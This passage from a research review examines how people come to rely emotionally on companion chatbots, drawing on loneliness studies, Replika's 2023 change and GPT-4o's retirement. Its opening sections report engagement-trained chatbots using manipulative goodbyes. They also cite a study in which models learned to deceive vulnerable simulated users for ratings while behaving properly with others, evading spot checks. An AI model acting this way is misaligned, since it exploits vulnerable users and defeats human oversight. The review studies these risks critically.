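The software would send the last reply, because it has data on which replies tend to get an answer but not on whether the user needs sleep. De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that a real reward model could easily learn to favor such replies, since people sent far more messages after a similar one than after a polite goodbye.

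Irvine and colleagues tried several definitions of a good reply. They predicted whether the user would write again, and also whether the user would accept the reply without asking the app for another. They tested the resulting chatbots on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared each with a version that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
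|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would make it 13. The version that lengthened conversations most was the least effective at bringing people back. Replies that people were happy to accept barely lengthened conversations but kept about twice as many extra users than that version did. A company that cares more about subscriptions than time spent chatting therefore has some reason to avoid replies that irritate people.

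Chai's paper did not measure reliance or wellbeing, and the company has since moved to its own models. Its app also had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five that used them, so training for engagement can't be the whole explanation. Imitation may also contribute, since any romantic fiction in a model's training data presumably includes many characters who beg someone to stay.

Training a chatbot on user approval can also teach it to manipulate users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to win positive ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when that earned better ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving properly with everyone else.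 A company that checked only a small random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often this happens in commercial apps.

### When attachment ties people to a company

The company that runs a chatbot controls its price, its model and the stored history of each user's relationship with it. Namvarpour and colleagues argue that this control can turn emotional attachment into technical and economic dependence. They found this theme in 584 posts, about 15% of those they analysed. They had searched for posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the 15% isn't an estimate of how common the problem is.

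One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable, and another considered spending money they didn't really have to see how a new companion would develop. An attached user may weigh the price against the loss of a partner, rather than against the value of the features as an ordinary subscriber would.

Reliance is partly technical, because companions are hard to move to another account or service. Some users copied old conversations into a new account to continue with the same characters. One user found waiting for access to return intolerable and built a replacement for the whole platform with an AI coding tool. Another could have recreated a character on a different service but felt that it wouldn't be the same companion, since its personality depended partly on the original company's model.

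People may overestimate how hard it would be to switch. Hwang and colleagues found that within weeks, experienced users started to rate a plain new chatbot similarly to their own companion, although none of them had to give up the old one. This kind of lock-in also depends on an existing attachment, so it helps to explain why some people stay, but not how a casual user becomes attached.

### The companies' defence and the complaint against Replika

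Luka has marketed Replika as "the AI companion who cares", and companies can reasonably argue that warmth and constant availability are what help people. Someone who is lonely at night would get little help from a chatbot that was cold, forgetful and unavailable at that hour. Irvine and colleagues make a similar case for engagement, assuming that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and return more often.

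Earlier research by De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness because people feel heard. Some of the users Namvarpour and colleagues studied said that age restrictions had taken away something that helped them cope. But in a study by Kirk and colleagues, using a warm chatbot for a month had no lasting benefit over using a cold one.

The defence is weakest for manipulative goodbyes, which lengthened conversations without making people enjoy them more. A longer conversation therefore isn't always a sign of a happier user. Flourish also offers support around the clock, but it produced no manipulative goodbyes in 200 attempts, so a companion can evidently be always available without using them.

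In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Luka, Replika's maker. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) says that Replika's advertising targets vulnerable people with promises of therapeutic benefits that lack clinical validation. The groups also allege that the app's design encourages emotional dependence. Adam Billen of Encode called Replika "a manipulative platform engineered to exploit users". Luka did not respond to TIME magazine's requests for comment, according to the opening of TIME's report, reprinted in OAIMA's *AI App Faces FTC Complaint* (2025).

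These are allegations, and a complaint does not oblige the FTC to act. The advertising claim is probably easier to prove than the design claim, because the FTC could compare Luka's promises with the evidence for them. To prove that a design is unfair under US law, the FTC would have to show that it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Researchers have not yet measured the injury or benefit from most of Replika's features well enough to weigh one against the other.

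## Which personal and social circumstances make reliance more likely?

Loneliness is the most obvious explanation for why some users of companion chatbots come to rely on them and others don't, and it is the one researchers have studied most. It could be a cause of reliance, a result of it, or both.

### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Character.AI users who mainly want company tend to have lower wellbeing. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 users and measured their wellbeing with six questions on matters such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. Users who gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI scored about half a standard deviation lower than the others. The gap was wider among those who used chatbots intensively or told them a lot about themselves.

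Across all users, however, more intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing. Someone who spends every evening role-playing with a chatbot may be happy, so heavy use alone is a poor sign that someone is struggling.

Confiding in other people tends to have the opposite effect, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. Two of the researchers suspect that confiding in a chatbot works less well because it can't share anything of its own and may respond badly to emotional conversations. A simpler explanation is that people going through something awful have more to confide.

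Having few close friends and relatives seems to be only a small part of why people use Character.AI for company. Users with smaller networks were more likely to say that they mainly wanted company, and more willing to confide. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation in who said they mainly wanted company. Single people were slightly less likely to say so than people with partners. Among the 237 people who donated their chats, those with small networks had no more companionable conversations than anyone else.

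Zhang and colleagues followed up with their participants about a year later, and 439 of the 1,182 people they had surveyed by then replied. Those who had used chatbots more intensively at the start were now using them more for companionship and telling them more. This fits the idea that using chatbots leads people to use them more, whatever their reason for starting.

People whose use stayed high also had slightly lower wellbeing, even after the researchers accounted for wellbeing at the start. Most of this link ran through spending less time with other people in person. For each standard deviation of more intensive use, people spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives

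0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations of lost wellbeing,

which is tiny.

The follow-up also can't show whether chatbot use came before or after people began spending less time with others. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. A man who lost his job in the tenth month, stopped seeing his colleagues and started talking to a chatbot character instead would fit the pattern, although the chatbot had not kept him from anyone. The researchers' main analysis didn't test whether people with low wellbeing at the start went on to use chatbots more.

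### Does loneliness come first?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They asked about social uses of chatbots, such as regular conversation, companionship and advice on life decisions. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents reported at least one such use.

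The results depended on how Folk and Dunn measured loneliness. When they used a single question about feeling emotionally isolated, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection.

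Only the link from disconnection to chatbot use appeared on both measures, so the study is stronger evidence that disconnected people turn to chatbots than that using chatbots makes people more disconnected. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory.

If loneliness led to chatbot use but not the reverse, loneliness would rise first, use would follow, and people who gave up the chatbot would stay as lonely as before. A shared cause is harder to spot. Suppose a woman's closest friend moves away in March, she starts chatting to Replika in April, and her other friendships fade over the summer. The friend's departure would explain both her chatbot use and her growing isolation, but surveys in March, July and November would show her use rising before her isolation got worse, as if Replika had isolated her.

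### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who talks to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to different activities for 15 minutes and measured how lonely they felt before and after.

| Activity | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a companion chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
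| Talking to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 (could be chance) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, but that person was a stranger doing the same online task. A chat with a friend might have helped more. The groups were also small, with 32 to 58 people each. The difference between the chatbot and YouTube could also be due to chance, based on a rough calculation from the published statistics.

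In a larger experiment, people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only reported how lonely they were. Loneliness fell by about six points on average during the daily chats, and this effect didn't wear off after the first few days. But loneliness also fell over the week in the comparison group.

After a chat, people were about five points less lonely than the comparison group, who had no chatbot. The chat itself had lowered their loneliness by about six points, so they must have started each session roughly as lonely as that group. The relief seems to have been temporary, gone by the next day, though a week may be too short for a lasting benefit to appear.

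The same researchers then compared a caring companion with a formal assistant built on the same model. The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by 2.1, mostly because people felt heard by the companion. This is good evidence that the relief is real and depends on how the chatbot responds.

### Replika's student users

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. On a standard questionnaire, 90% were lonely, and 43% were severely or very severely lonely. Yet 90% felt they had at least a medium level of support from others.

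Thirty students said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. Among the other students, 23% said it had encouraged their relationships with people, 8% said it had displaced those relationships, and 69% reported neither.

These accounts deserve serious attention, particularly those of the 30. But students who felt worse after talking to Replika had probably stopped within the first month, so the survey would have missed them. Nobody knows what the friendships of the students who kept using it would have been like without it. Maples and colleagues compare their 90% loneliness rate with the 53% that other research found among American college students, but they can't tell whether loneliness first drew their participants to Replika. They also collected the answers in late 2021, when the pandemic may still have been keeping many students apart.

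### How relief can lead to more loneliness

A chatbot can ease someone's loneliness for an evening but leave them lonelier within a month. Suppose Tom scores 40 out of 100 for loneliness when he gets home, and half an hour with a chatbot lowers his score by 6. Because he feels better, he stops phoning his sister in the evenings. As they drift apart, his score when he gets home rises by 1 point a week.

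| | On getting home | After chatting |
|---|---|---|
| First evening | 40 | 34 |
| Four weeks later | 44 | 38 |
| Eight weeks later | 48 | 42 |

Each chat still relieves Tom's loneliness as much as the first one did, but after eight weeks he is lonelier at the end of a chat than he was before his first one. Measuring his loneliness before and after each chat would show steady relief, while comparing him with a similar man who had no chatbot would show harm. Tom would probably notice only the relief, because it comes within minutes and the missed phone calls take weeks to affect him. As his evenings get worse, he also has more reason to open the app.

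In a large trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while others carried on as usual. The first group ended up lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the second, and ate more dinners alone. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the difference can't be explained by lonelier or unhappier people being more likely to talk to AI.

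Fréget suggests in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a report on the trial, that talking to AI may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination" and leave people a little less inclined to go out. If so, a chatbot could add to loneliness even when it takes up very little time.

Several smaller trials found no such harm, possibly because of their size. The French trial had 12,365 participants, while only 155 people finished Guingrich and Graziano's comparison of Replika with word games, so the French trial could detect an effect about a ninth as large. Kirk and colleagues' trial was also large, but it compared a warm chatbot with a cold one, so it could not have detected harm that both caused. The French participants also talked to AI because researchers had asked them to, and a daily conversation about personal matters may be more dispiriting for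 people who did not choose it.

For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. Half stopped using them for two weeks and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell slightly more in the two-week group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and that group also saw more people in person.

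Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a fifth had never used it socially. In their comments, 7.7% of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or conversation that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Practical use can therefore reduce contact with other people even if nobody confides in the chatbot. Someone who only wanted help with spreadsheets might then have fewer people to talk to when something goes wrong. But anyone who relied heavily on ChatGPT for comfort was unlikely to give it up for $40, so the trial can't show what would have happened to them.

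Human company may also ease loneliness partly because it lets people look after someone else. In the trial that paired first-year students with a chatbot or another student, the chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners and seemed to ease negative moods. But UBC reports that students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Li, one of the researchers, suspects that chatbots are less effective against loneliness because people receive support from them without giving any.

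None of these trials shows that lonely people are more likely to become reliant on a chatbot, as opposed to using one or feeling better after a chat. But it is a reasonable guess, because someone who feels lonely every night gets relief from a chatbot more often than someone who rarely does. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* similarly suggests that lonely people may come to a chatbot as a safe substitute for human company rather than for novelty. It also cites a large study of Japanese adults, in which companion chatbot use was most strongly linked to higher wellbeing among the loneliest. The people a chatbot helps most may also have the most reason to keep using it.

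### Anxiety, personality and attachment style

Social anxiety is different from loneliness, though the two often go together. A socially anxious student may live with five friendly people and still be unable to tell any of them that she is failing a course. She can tell a chatbot without risking an awkward silence or a disappointed look. Avoiding a frightening situation brings relief but also prevents people from finding out that it would have been fine, so confiding only in a chatbot could keep her anxious. Confiding in a chatbot could also be useful practice, as it was for the Replika user who told Marita Skjuve that talking to people had become easier.

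The evidence doesn't yet show which is more common. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on other technologies, which found that young people with social phobia may go online for comfort, become more isolated, and so go back online. The same may well happen with chatbots, but they reply kindly to almost anything, unlike strangers on social media.

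Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that problematic use, social network size and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel bad) predicted loneliness, while the amount of chatbot use didn't directly predict it. Someone who worries a lot might find it harder both to stop chatting and to feel close to people, so part of the link between problematic use and loneliness could come from personality. Because the survey included only regular users, it can't show whether anxious people are more likely to become regular users.

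Attachment style is a person's usual way of handling closeness. People with an anxious style worry that others will leave them and want a lot of reassurance, while people with an avoidant style are uncomfortable depending on anyone. A chatbot might appeal to both, since it can reassure an anxious person as often as they ask, and an avoidant person can confide in it without owing it anything. In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues found that participants who tended to form stronger attachments were lonelier at the end, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more emotionally dependent on it. These results were exploratory, and dependence might itself increase trust.

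Personal traits may matter less than these theories suggest. Suh and colleagues followed up 114 people and found that most of the traits they had measured didn't predict problematic use. But a sample that small would miss a modest correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time, and many of the more impulsive participants had already dropped out. The result is a reason to doubt that any one trait has a large effect, but several traits could still have small effects.

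### Illness, loss and inconvenient hours

Illness can cut people off from others just when they have more to talk about. Vera, who fell in love with Claude, vented to it about her illness, and a few people in the 2019 Replika survey had tried the app because disability or illness kept them from seeing anyone. Sick people may also turn to a chatbot, which doesn't get bored, because they worry about boring their friends with the same symptoms every week.

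Bereavement could have a stronger effect, because it causes distress and can also take away the person someone would normally turn to. Attachment theory predicts that people will then look for comfort elsewhere. However, Folk and Dunn's survey gives little support to the general idea that upheaval leads people to use chatbots. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that major life events did not lead to more social chatbot use four months later. People felt less connected after a breakup, but they didn't use chatbots more.

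The events Hedrih lists are moving home, breaking up, starting a steady relationship and becoming a parent, so the result may not apply to a death or a serious illness. Surveys four months apart could also miss someone who talked to Replika every night for three weeks after a breakup and then stopped. Most people in the survey never used chatbots socially. A breakup may matter more for someone who already has a chatbot on their phone, like the young man in Germany who began confiding in ChatGPT when he moved to a new city.

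Some people have friends but can't reach them when they want to talk. Marta, the invented night-shift nurse, relies on Replika because her friends are asleep when she gets home. A survey that only counted her friends would not record this, which may be part of why network size explains so little about reliance.

### Teenagers and older adults

Pew's survey found that young adults are more likely than older adults to try chatbots for emotional support. *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults* suggests that this is partly because people between about 18 and 29 depend heavily on friends at an age when their friendships are changing. Someone who has just left school or moved for a first job can have many friends but none who live nearby.

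Being young may matter less once people are using a chatbot. Among the adults in Zhang and colleagues' first survey, older Character.AI users reported slightly more intensive use than younger ones, and age had no clear relation to whether people mainly wanted company. But older people who choose an app full of fictional characters are probably unusual for their age.

The most detailed evidence on teenagers' reliance comes from their own posts. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues analysed 318 posts from the Character.AI community on Reddit by users who appeared to be between 13 and 17. Many had started using the app for support or creative play. They described becoming strongly attached, needing more and more time with the chatbot, and feeling distressed when they couldn't use it. Some had lost sleep, done worse at school or grown apart from people they knew.

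The posts show that role-play and storytelling can lead to serious problems for some teenagers. They can't show how many teenagers are affected, because the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy". Teenagers may be more vulnerable than adults because they are still learning to manage their feelings and relationships, but the study couldn't test this because it had no adults to compare them with.

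Older adults often have different reasons to be lonely than younger people, such as the death of a partner or difficulty getting around. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't, after the researchers allowed for differences in health, household and other circumstances.

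Chatbot users scored lower than non-users on a short loneliness questionnaire, and the difference was largest among people with few friends and relatives to turn to. The gap was 1.6 points for people with a fairly small network and 0.7 points for those with a fairly large one.

Among the users, however, those who were more emotionally dependent on AI were lonelier. Chen and colleagues defined dependence by signs such as being upset when the chatbot was unavailable and finding it hard to limit conversations. Chatting may make some people less lonely, and those who can't stop may be the ones whose loneliness it doesn't relieve. Dependence might also make people lonelier, but a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations. The sample also wasn't random, and older people who volunteer for a survey about AI may be getting on better with it than most.

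These results can be consistent with those from Character.AI, where people who wanted company were worse off. Zhang and colleagues compared those people with other Character.AI users, while Chen and colleagues compared companionship users with people who didn't use AI for companionship at all. Companionship users could be better off than people with no one to talk to and worse off than people who use a chatbot for fun.

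### Secrecy and online communities

Other people can make reliance more likely by disapproving of it. Some of the ChatGPT and Replika users in *Digital Companionship* said stigma was a difficulty, and Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues cite research showing that teenagers rarely tell their families about their chatbot use. If a man hides his Replika from his friends, they can't tell him he uses it too much. If he also tells only Replika about his day, he may come to feel more distant from his friends and closer to the chatbot.

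Embarrassment probably also keeps some people from trying companion chatbots or leads them to quit, so reducing the stigma could increase the number of users while making each of them less isolated. The effect of secrecy is also hard to measure, partly because the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale counts hiding one's use as a sign of a problem. Someone who hides it only because friends would laugh therefore gets a higher score. Others may hide their use because it is already out of control.

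Online communities give people somewhere to talk about a chatbot without being mocked. Reddit's Character.AI community has more than 2.5 million members, and Yuan, Cheng and Duan (2024), in *Impact of media dependence*, mention a group called "Man–machine Love" on the Chinese platform Douban with more than 9,600. Someone who is uneasy about calling a chatbot her boyfriend can find thousands of people in these communities who use the word that way. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI introduce their chatbot partners to one another and post pictures of themselves as couples, as people do with human partners.

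Users also teach one another how to keep a relationship going. In posts on Replika's Reddit community, users complained that the chatbot kept forgetting things and described repeatedly coaching it to remember their names and interests, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*. Newcomers who read such posts may learn to work on the chatbot's memory lapses when they might otherwise have deleted the app, and the effort could also make them more attached.

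But communities can also help people notice a problem. The teenagers who wrote about losing sleep and falling behind at school were posting in the Character.AI community, where other heavy users could recognise their own behaviour in their posts. A forum also provides human contact for someone with few friends, even if the discussion is about chatbots.

Researchers don't know whether these communities increase reliance overall. People who join one are often attached to their chatbot already, so forums may be full of devoted users only because such users seek them out. A company could test this by inviting a random half of its new users to join a forum, then asking both halves six months later how they would feel about losing the chatbot.

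## What happens when use is interrupted by the company, the law or the user?

People often learn how much they rely on a chatbot when they lose it. If Replika went down for a week, one person who chatted for 20 minutes a night might watch television instead, while another with the same usage record might be unable to sleep. Real interruptions are therefore a useful check on the surveys, most of which asked people to imagine losing a chatbot, and on the trials, which measured sadness at the end of a paid study.

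Interruptions that a company imposes on everyone are easier to interpret than decisions to quit. A woman who deletes Replika in June may have met somebody in May, which would also explain why she doesn't miss it. A software update reaches everyone on the same day, regardless of what is happening in their lives.

Users' reactions to an update are an imperfect measure of how much they relied on the chatbot. Companies usually change a chatbot instead of removing it, and some users are angry because they paid for a feature that no longer works. Losing something can also make people want it more, so their reaction may overstate how much they relied on it before.

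### Replika in February 2023

In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and to emotionally vulnerable people. Within days, Replika stopped taking part in erotic role-play, including with adults outside Italy who had paid to have it as a romantic partner.

Accounts differ on the reason for the change. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, links it to the Italian authority's concerns, while The Debrief's *She Was and Is Pregnant with My Babies* attributes it to complaints about sexually aggressive messages. Both may have played a part. Eugenia Kuyda, then head of Luka, said the company had never intended Replika for erotic conversation. Users replied by pointing to its sexually suggestive advertisements.

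The chatbot kept its name and face but behaved differently when users flirted with it. Someone who thought of Replika as a wife could easily take this as a rejection. Moderators of Replika's main Reddit community posted suicide-prevention resources. In late March, Luka restored the earlier behavior for people who had joined before February, and Kuyda acknowledged that the abrupt change had hurt them.

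### Posts before and after two updates

De Freitas and colleagues published the largest study of the reaction in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Boles reports that they analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after a major update to each. The ChatGPT update was the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made the chatbot colder and less flattering than GPT-4o, which many users had grown fond of.

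| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common in both communities. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". In an earlier working paper version of the study, De Freitas and colleagues found that people who felt more strongly that their Replika had become a different individual mourned it more and valued the new version less. So the missing sexual content was probably only part of what upset them.

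In surveys by the same group, Replika users predicted they would mourn their chatbot. The posts show that at least some users did react to a changed chatbot much as people react to a breakup.

The percentages count posts, not people, so they are hard to convert into a number of grieving users. For example, if a community had 100 posts a day, 13 of them negative, about 40 extra negative posts a day would raise the negative share to 38%, assuming the other 87 posts continued as before. Those 40 posts could come from 40 people writing one each or four people writing ten each.

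Not all of the negative posts were about attachment. A Replika subscriber could be furious at losing something he had paid for, and a programmer could be annoyed that GPT-5 had disrupted the way she worked. The mental-health figures are more specific, but they depend on words such as "depressed" and "suicide", so a post explaining that Replika had once helped with depression might count. De Freitas told Boles that the study captured only language and made no clinical assessment. He also expects the average user to react less strongly than people who post on Reddit.

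The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT. The larger rise for Replika fits the idea that more of its users want a relationship, but the two events differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Luka's change came as a surprise. ChatGPT's communities also include many people who use it only for work, whose posts would dilute the reaction of attached users.

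### How 29 romantic users coped

In the study that The Debrief describes, researchers recruited 29 users, aged 16 to 72, from Replika communities on Facebook and Reddit and asked them to write about their relationships and the 2023 change. All had chosen the romantic partner setting, and most were men.

Almost all of them said the removal had damaged their wellbeing and their bond with the chatbot. A 62-year-old man compared it to hearing "let's just be friends" from someone he loved who was suddenly behaving like another person. A 36-year-old man said he broke down in tears every night for seven to ten days. One woman cried for two days, less over the sex than out of fear that Luka would go bankrupt and she would lose her Replika husband.

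Many users blamed the developers rather than the chatbot. One woman said that the restriction had hurt her Replika too, and that he often complained about it. When a human partner turns cold, the other person may fall out of love, but these users could explain the coldness as something Luka had done to both of them. This let them stay loyal to their Replika while being angry at the company.

Some users became more committed after the interruption. One man talked less graphically, concentrated on affection and ended up loving his Replika more. "That's when I realized how real my feelings were for my Rep", said another user, who went on to role-play a wedding and honeymoon with the chatbot while hoping it would recover. The interruption revealed these users' attachment but also seems to have strengthened it, so reactions to a loss may overstate how much people relied on the chatbot beforehand.

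The researchers explain the loyalty with the investment model of commitment, a theory from research on human couples. According to the model, people stay partly because of what they have already put in, such as time and shared plans, and partly because their alternatives look worse. Some of the 29 participants had put a great deal into the relationship, including pretend marriages and pregnancies. A 28-year-old woman thought that leaving her Replika over a few problems would mean she had never really loved him.

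The survey reached people who still belonged to Replika communities after the change. Users who cared little and deleted the app were unlikely to answer, as were those who found the loss unbearable and left. The 29 accounts show how people who stayed coped with the loss.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu the same day. Users protested, and within days the company restored it for paying subscribers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised plenty of notice if the company ever withdrew GPT-4o again. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did not reverse the decision.

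OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, it is roughly 800,000 people. The percentage is also calculated from all users, including those on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some of the people who chose GPT-4o presumably preferred its writing style and were not emotionally attached to it.

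GPT-4o is a good parallel to Replika because OpenAI sold ChatGPT as an assistant. Someone who started using it for work emails and ended up talking to it every night about her divorce might not have thought of it as a companion until its manner changed. In *Saving My AI Boyfriend*, lilyofarrell interviewed a woman whose chatbot partner, Barry, stopped telling her he loved her and began to push back against intimacy after an update, and who then built a new platform to keep him.

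Few users go that far, but milder versions are common enough that researchers have catalogued them. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who write instructions telling the new model how to behave, or who move their companion to another company's chatbot. This is possible because much of what makes a companion recognisable is stored text. A user can save old conversations, summarise the character's habits and paste the summary into a different system. The new model's replies may still feel slightly wrong, because it has learned different patterns.

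De Freitas and colleagues' data cover only the weeks around August 2025, when GPT-4o was removed but soon came back. They can't show whether people recovered faster after the February 2026 removal, when they had two weeks' warning but no prospect of the model returning.

### Losses that don't feel final

*What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?* summarizes an MIT Media Lab analysis of posts from five communities about AI companions. The researchers found that users' distress depended less on the technical change than on how they interpreted it. Many saw their companion as separate from the company that ran it, so they could believe that it still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it. Some then got stuck trying to restore it from saved chats.

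Psychologists use the term ambiguous loss for grief without a clear ending, as when a relative goes missing. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of 14 studies, applies the term to the loss of chatbots that change or disappear. It also notes that mourners get little sympathy because other people don't regard the loss as real. A man whose Replika changes is unlikely to get the time off work and visits from neighbours that a widower would, and he may have nobody to tell, particularly if he had kept the chatbot secret.

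The review describes some people who cope by trying to rebuild the companion on another service and others who cope by avoiding all chatbots. Rebuilding suggests attachment to a particular character, since starting with a new one would have been much easier. Avoidance is harder to interpret, because people may stay away out of grief, distrust or relief at having escaped harm.

All 14 studies in the review concerned people who were attached to a companion chatbot or had lost one, so the review can't show how common grief is. The reviewers included only papers that were free to read, and they do not claim that the disruptions caused the distress.

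Grief is also not the same as emotional dependence. A person can cry for a week over losing something that mattered and then go back to normal. The man who broke down nightly for up to ten days seems to have stopped after that. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* limits the problem it proposes to people who repeatedly fail to adapt, with lasting distress or interference in daily life. Few studies have followed users for long enough after an update to distinguish grief from dependence.

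### People who leave by choice

Most people who stop using a companion chatbot probably just drift away. Many people in Verasight's survey who had tried a companion app used it only once, and few of Guingrich and Graziano's participants kept using Replika after their trial. People like these rarely write about leaving, because little happened. Forgetting to open Replika for a month is clearer evidence than a questionnaire that someone didn't need it.

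Other people's reliance on a chatbot can fade without a struggle when they need it less. One of Xie and Pentina's respondents lost interest in his Replika when social distancing ended, and one of Eom and Renner's deleted a therapy chat after deciding they could manage alone.

Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues studied teenagers' posts about Character.AI and found that they commonly stopped using it when they recognised that it was harming them, when the company introduced restrictions they disliked, or when they got more involved in life offline. A girl who joins a theatre group, for example, may use the app less because she is at rehearsal on the evenings she used to spend with it. This could work better than trying to resist the app alone in her room.

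Some of the teenagers relapsed, deleting the app and then reinstalling it because they missed it, sometimes more than once. Reddit now has communities, such as r/Character_AI_Recovery, for people who are trying to stop. Their posts are better evidence of dependence than grief over an update is, since the writers wanted to stop and found it hard. Reinstalling the app isn't necessarily a relapse, though, as someone may have deleted it in a bad mood and gone back because they enjoy it.

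Relapse is easy partly because deleting an app usually leaves the account in place. Suppose a student removes Character.AI from his phone on Sunday. On Thursday he fails a test, feels terrible and reinstalls it, and within a minute he is talking to the same character, with the old conversation still on the screen. If he had deleted his account, he would have had to start again without that conversation. But he might have wanted to keep it, which is a good reason to hesitate before deleting the account.

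Namvarpour and colleagues argue in their later study of teenagers that companies should give users technical and emotional support for leaving and let them take their data elsewhere. These aims can conflict, because a saved chat history protects a user whose app shuts down but also makes it easier for someone who wanted to quit to rebuild the companion.

Giving up a chatbot can be painless or even beneficial for people who don't depend on it. For example, the ChatGPT users whom Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid to stop for two weeks became slightly less lonely. But the man in Vecchione and colleagues' study who had a romance with a chatbot persona felt some withdrawal even though he only cut back.

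### New York, California and Italy

Governments have begun to impose their own limits, which mostly deal with deception, suicide and the protection of children. These limits address emotional reliance only indirectly.

| Measure | Main requirements | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | Operators must tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use, and must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts | In force since November 5, 2025 |
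| California's SB 243 | Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a plan for suicidal users. Users known to be minors must get a reminder every three hours to take a break, and protection from sexual content | In force since January 1, 2026, with yearly reports due from July 2027 |
| Italy's action against Replika | Luka may not process Italian users' data | Ban still in place, plus a fine of 5 million euros in 2025 |

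New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general, while California also lets people sue if a violation injures them. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and similar features that encourage excessive use. Legislators removed this restriction, so the final law doesn't restrict most of the features that might encourage reliance.

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing users' reliance before and after either state's law took effect. Reminders that the chatbot is software seem unlikely to do much, because nearly all the attached users in the interview studies already knew this. Namvarpour and colleagues found that knowing it did not prevent guilt or grief. One man in the survey of romantic Replika users said the emotional connection was real although "intellectually I know she is an AI".

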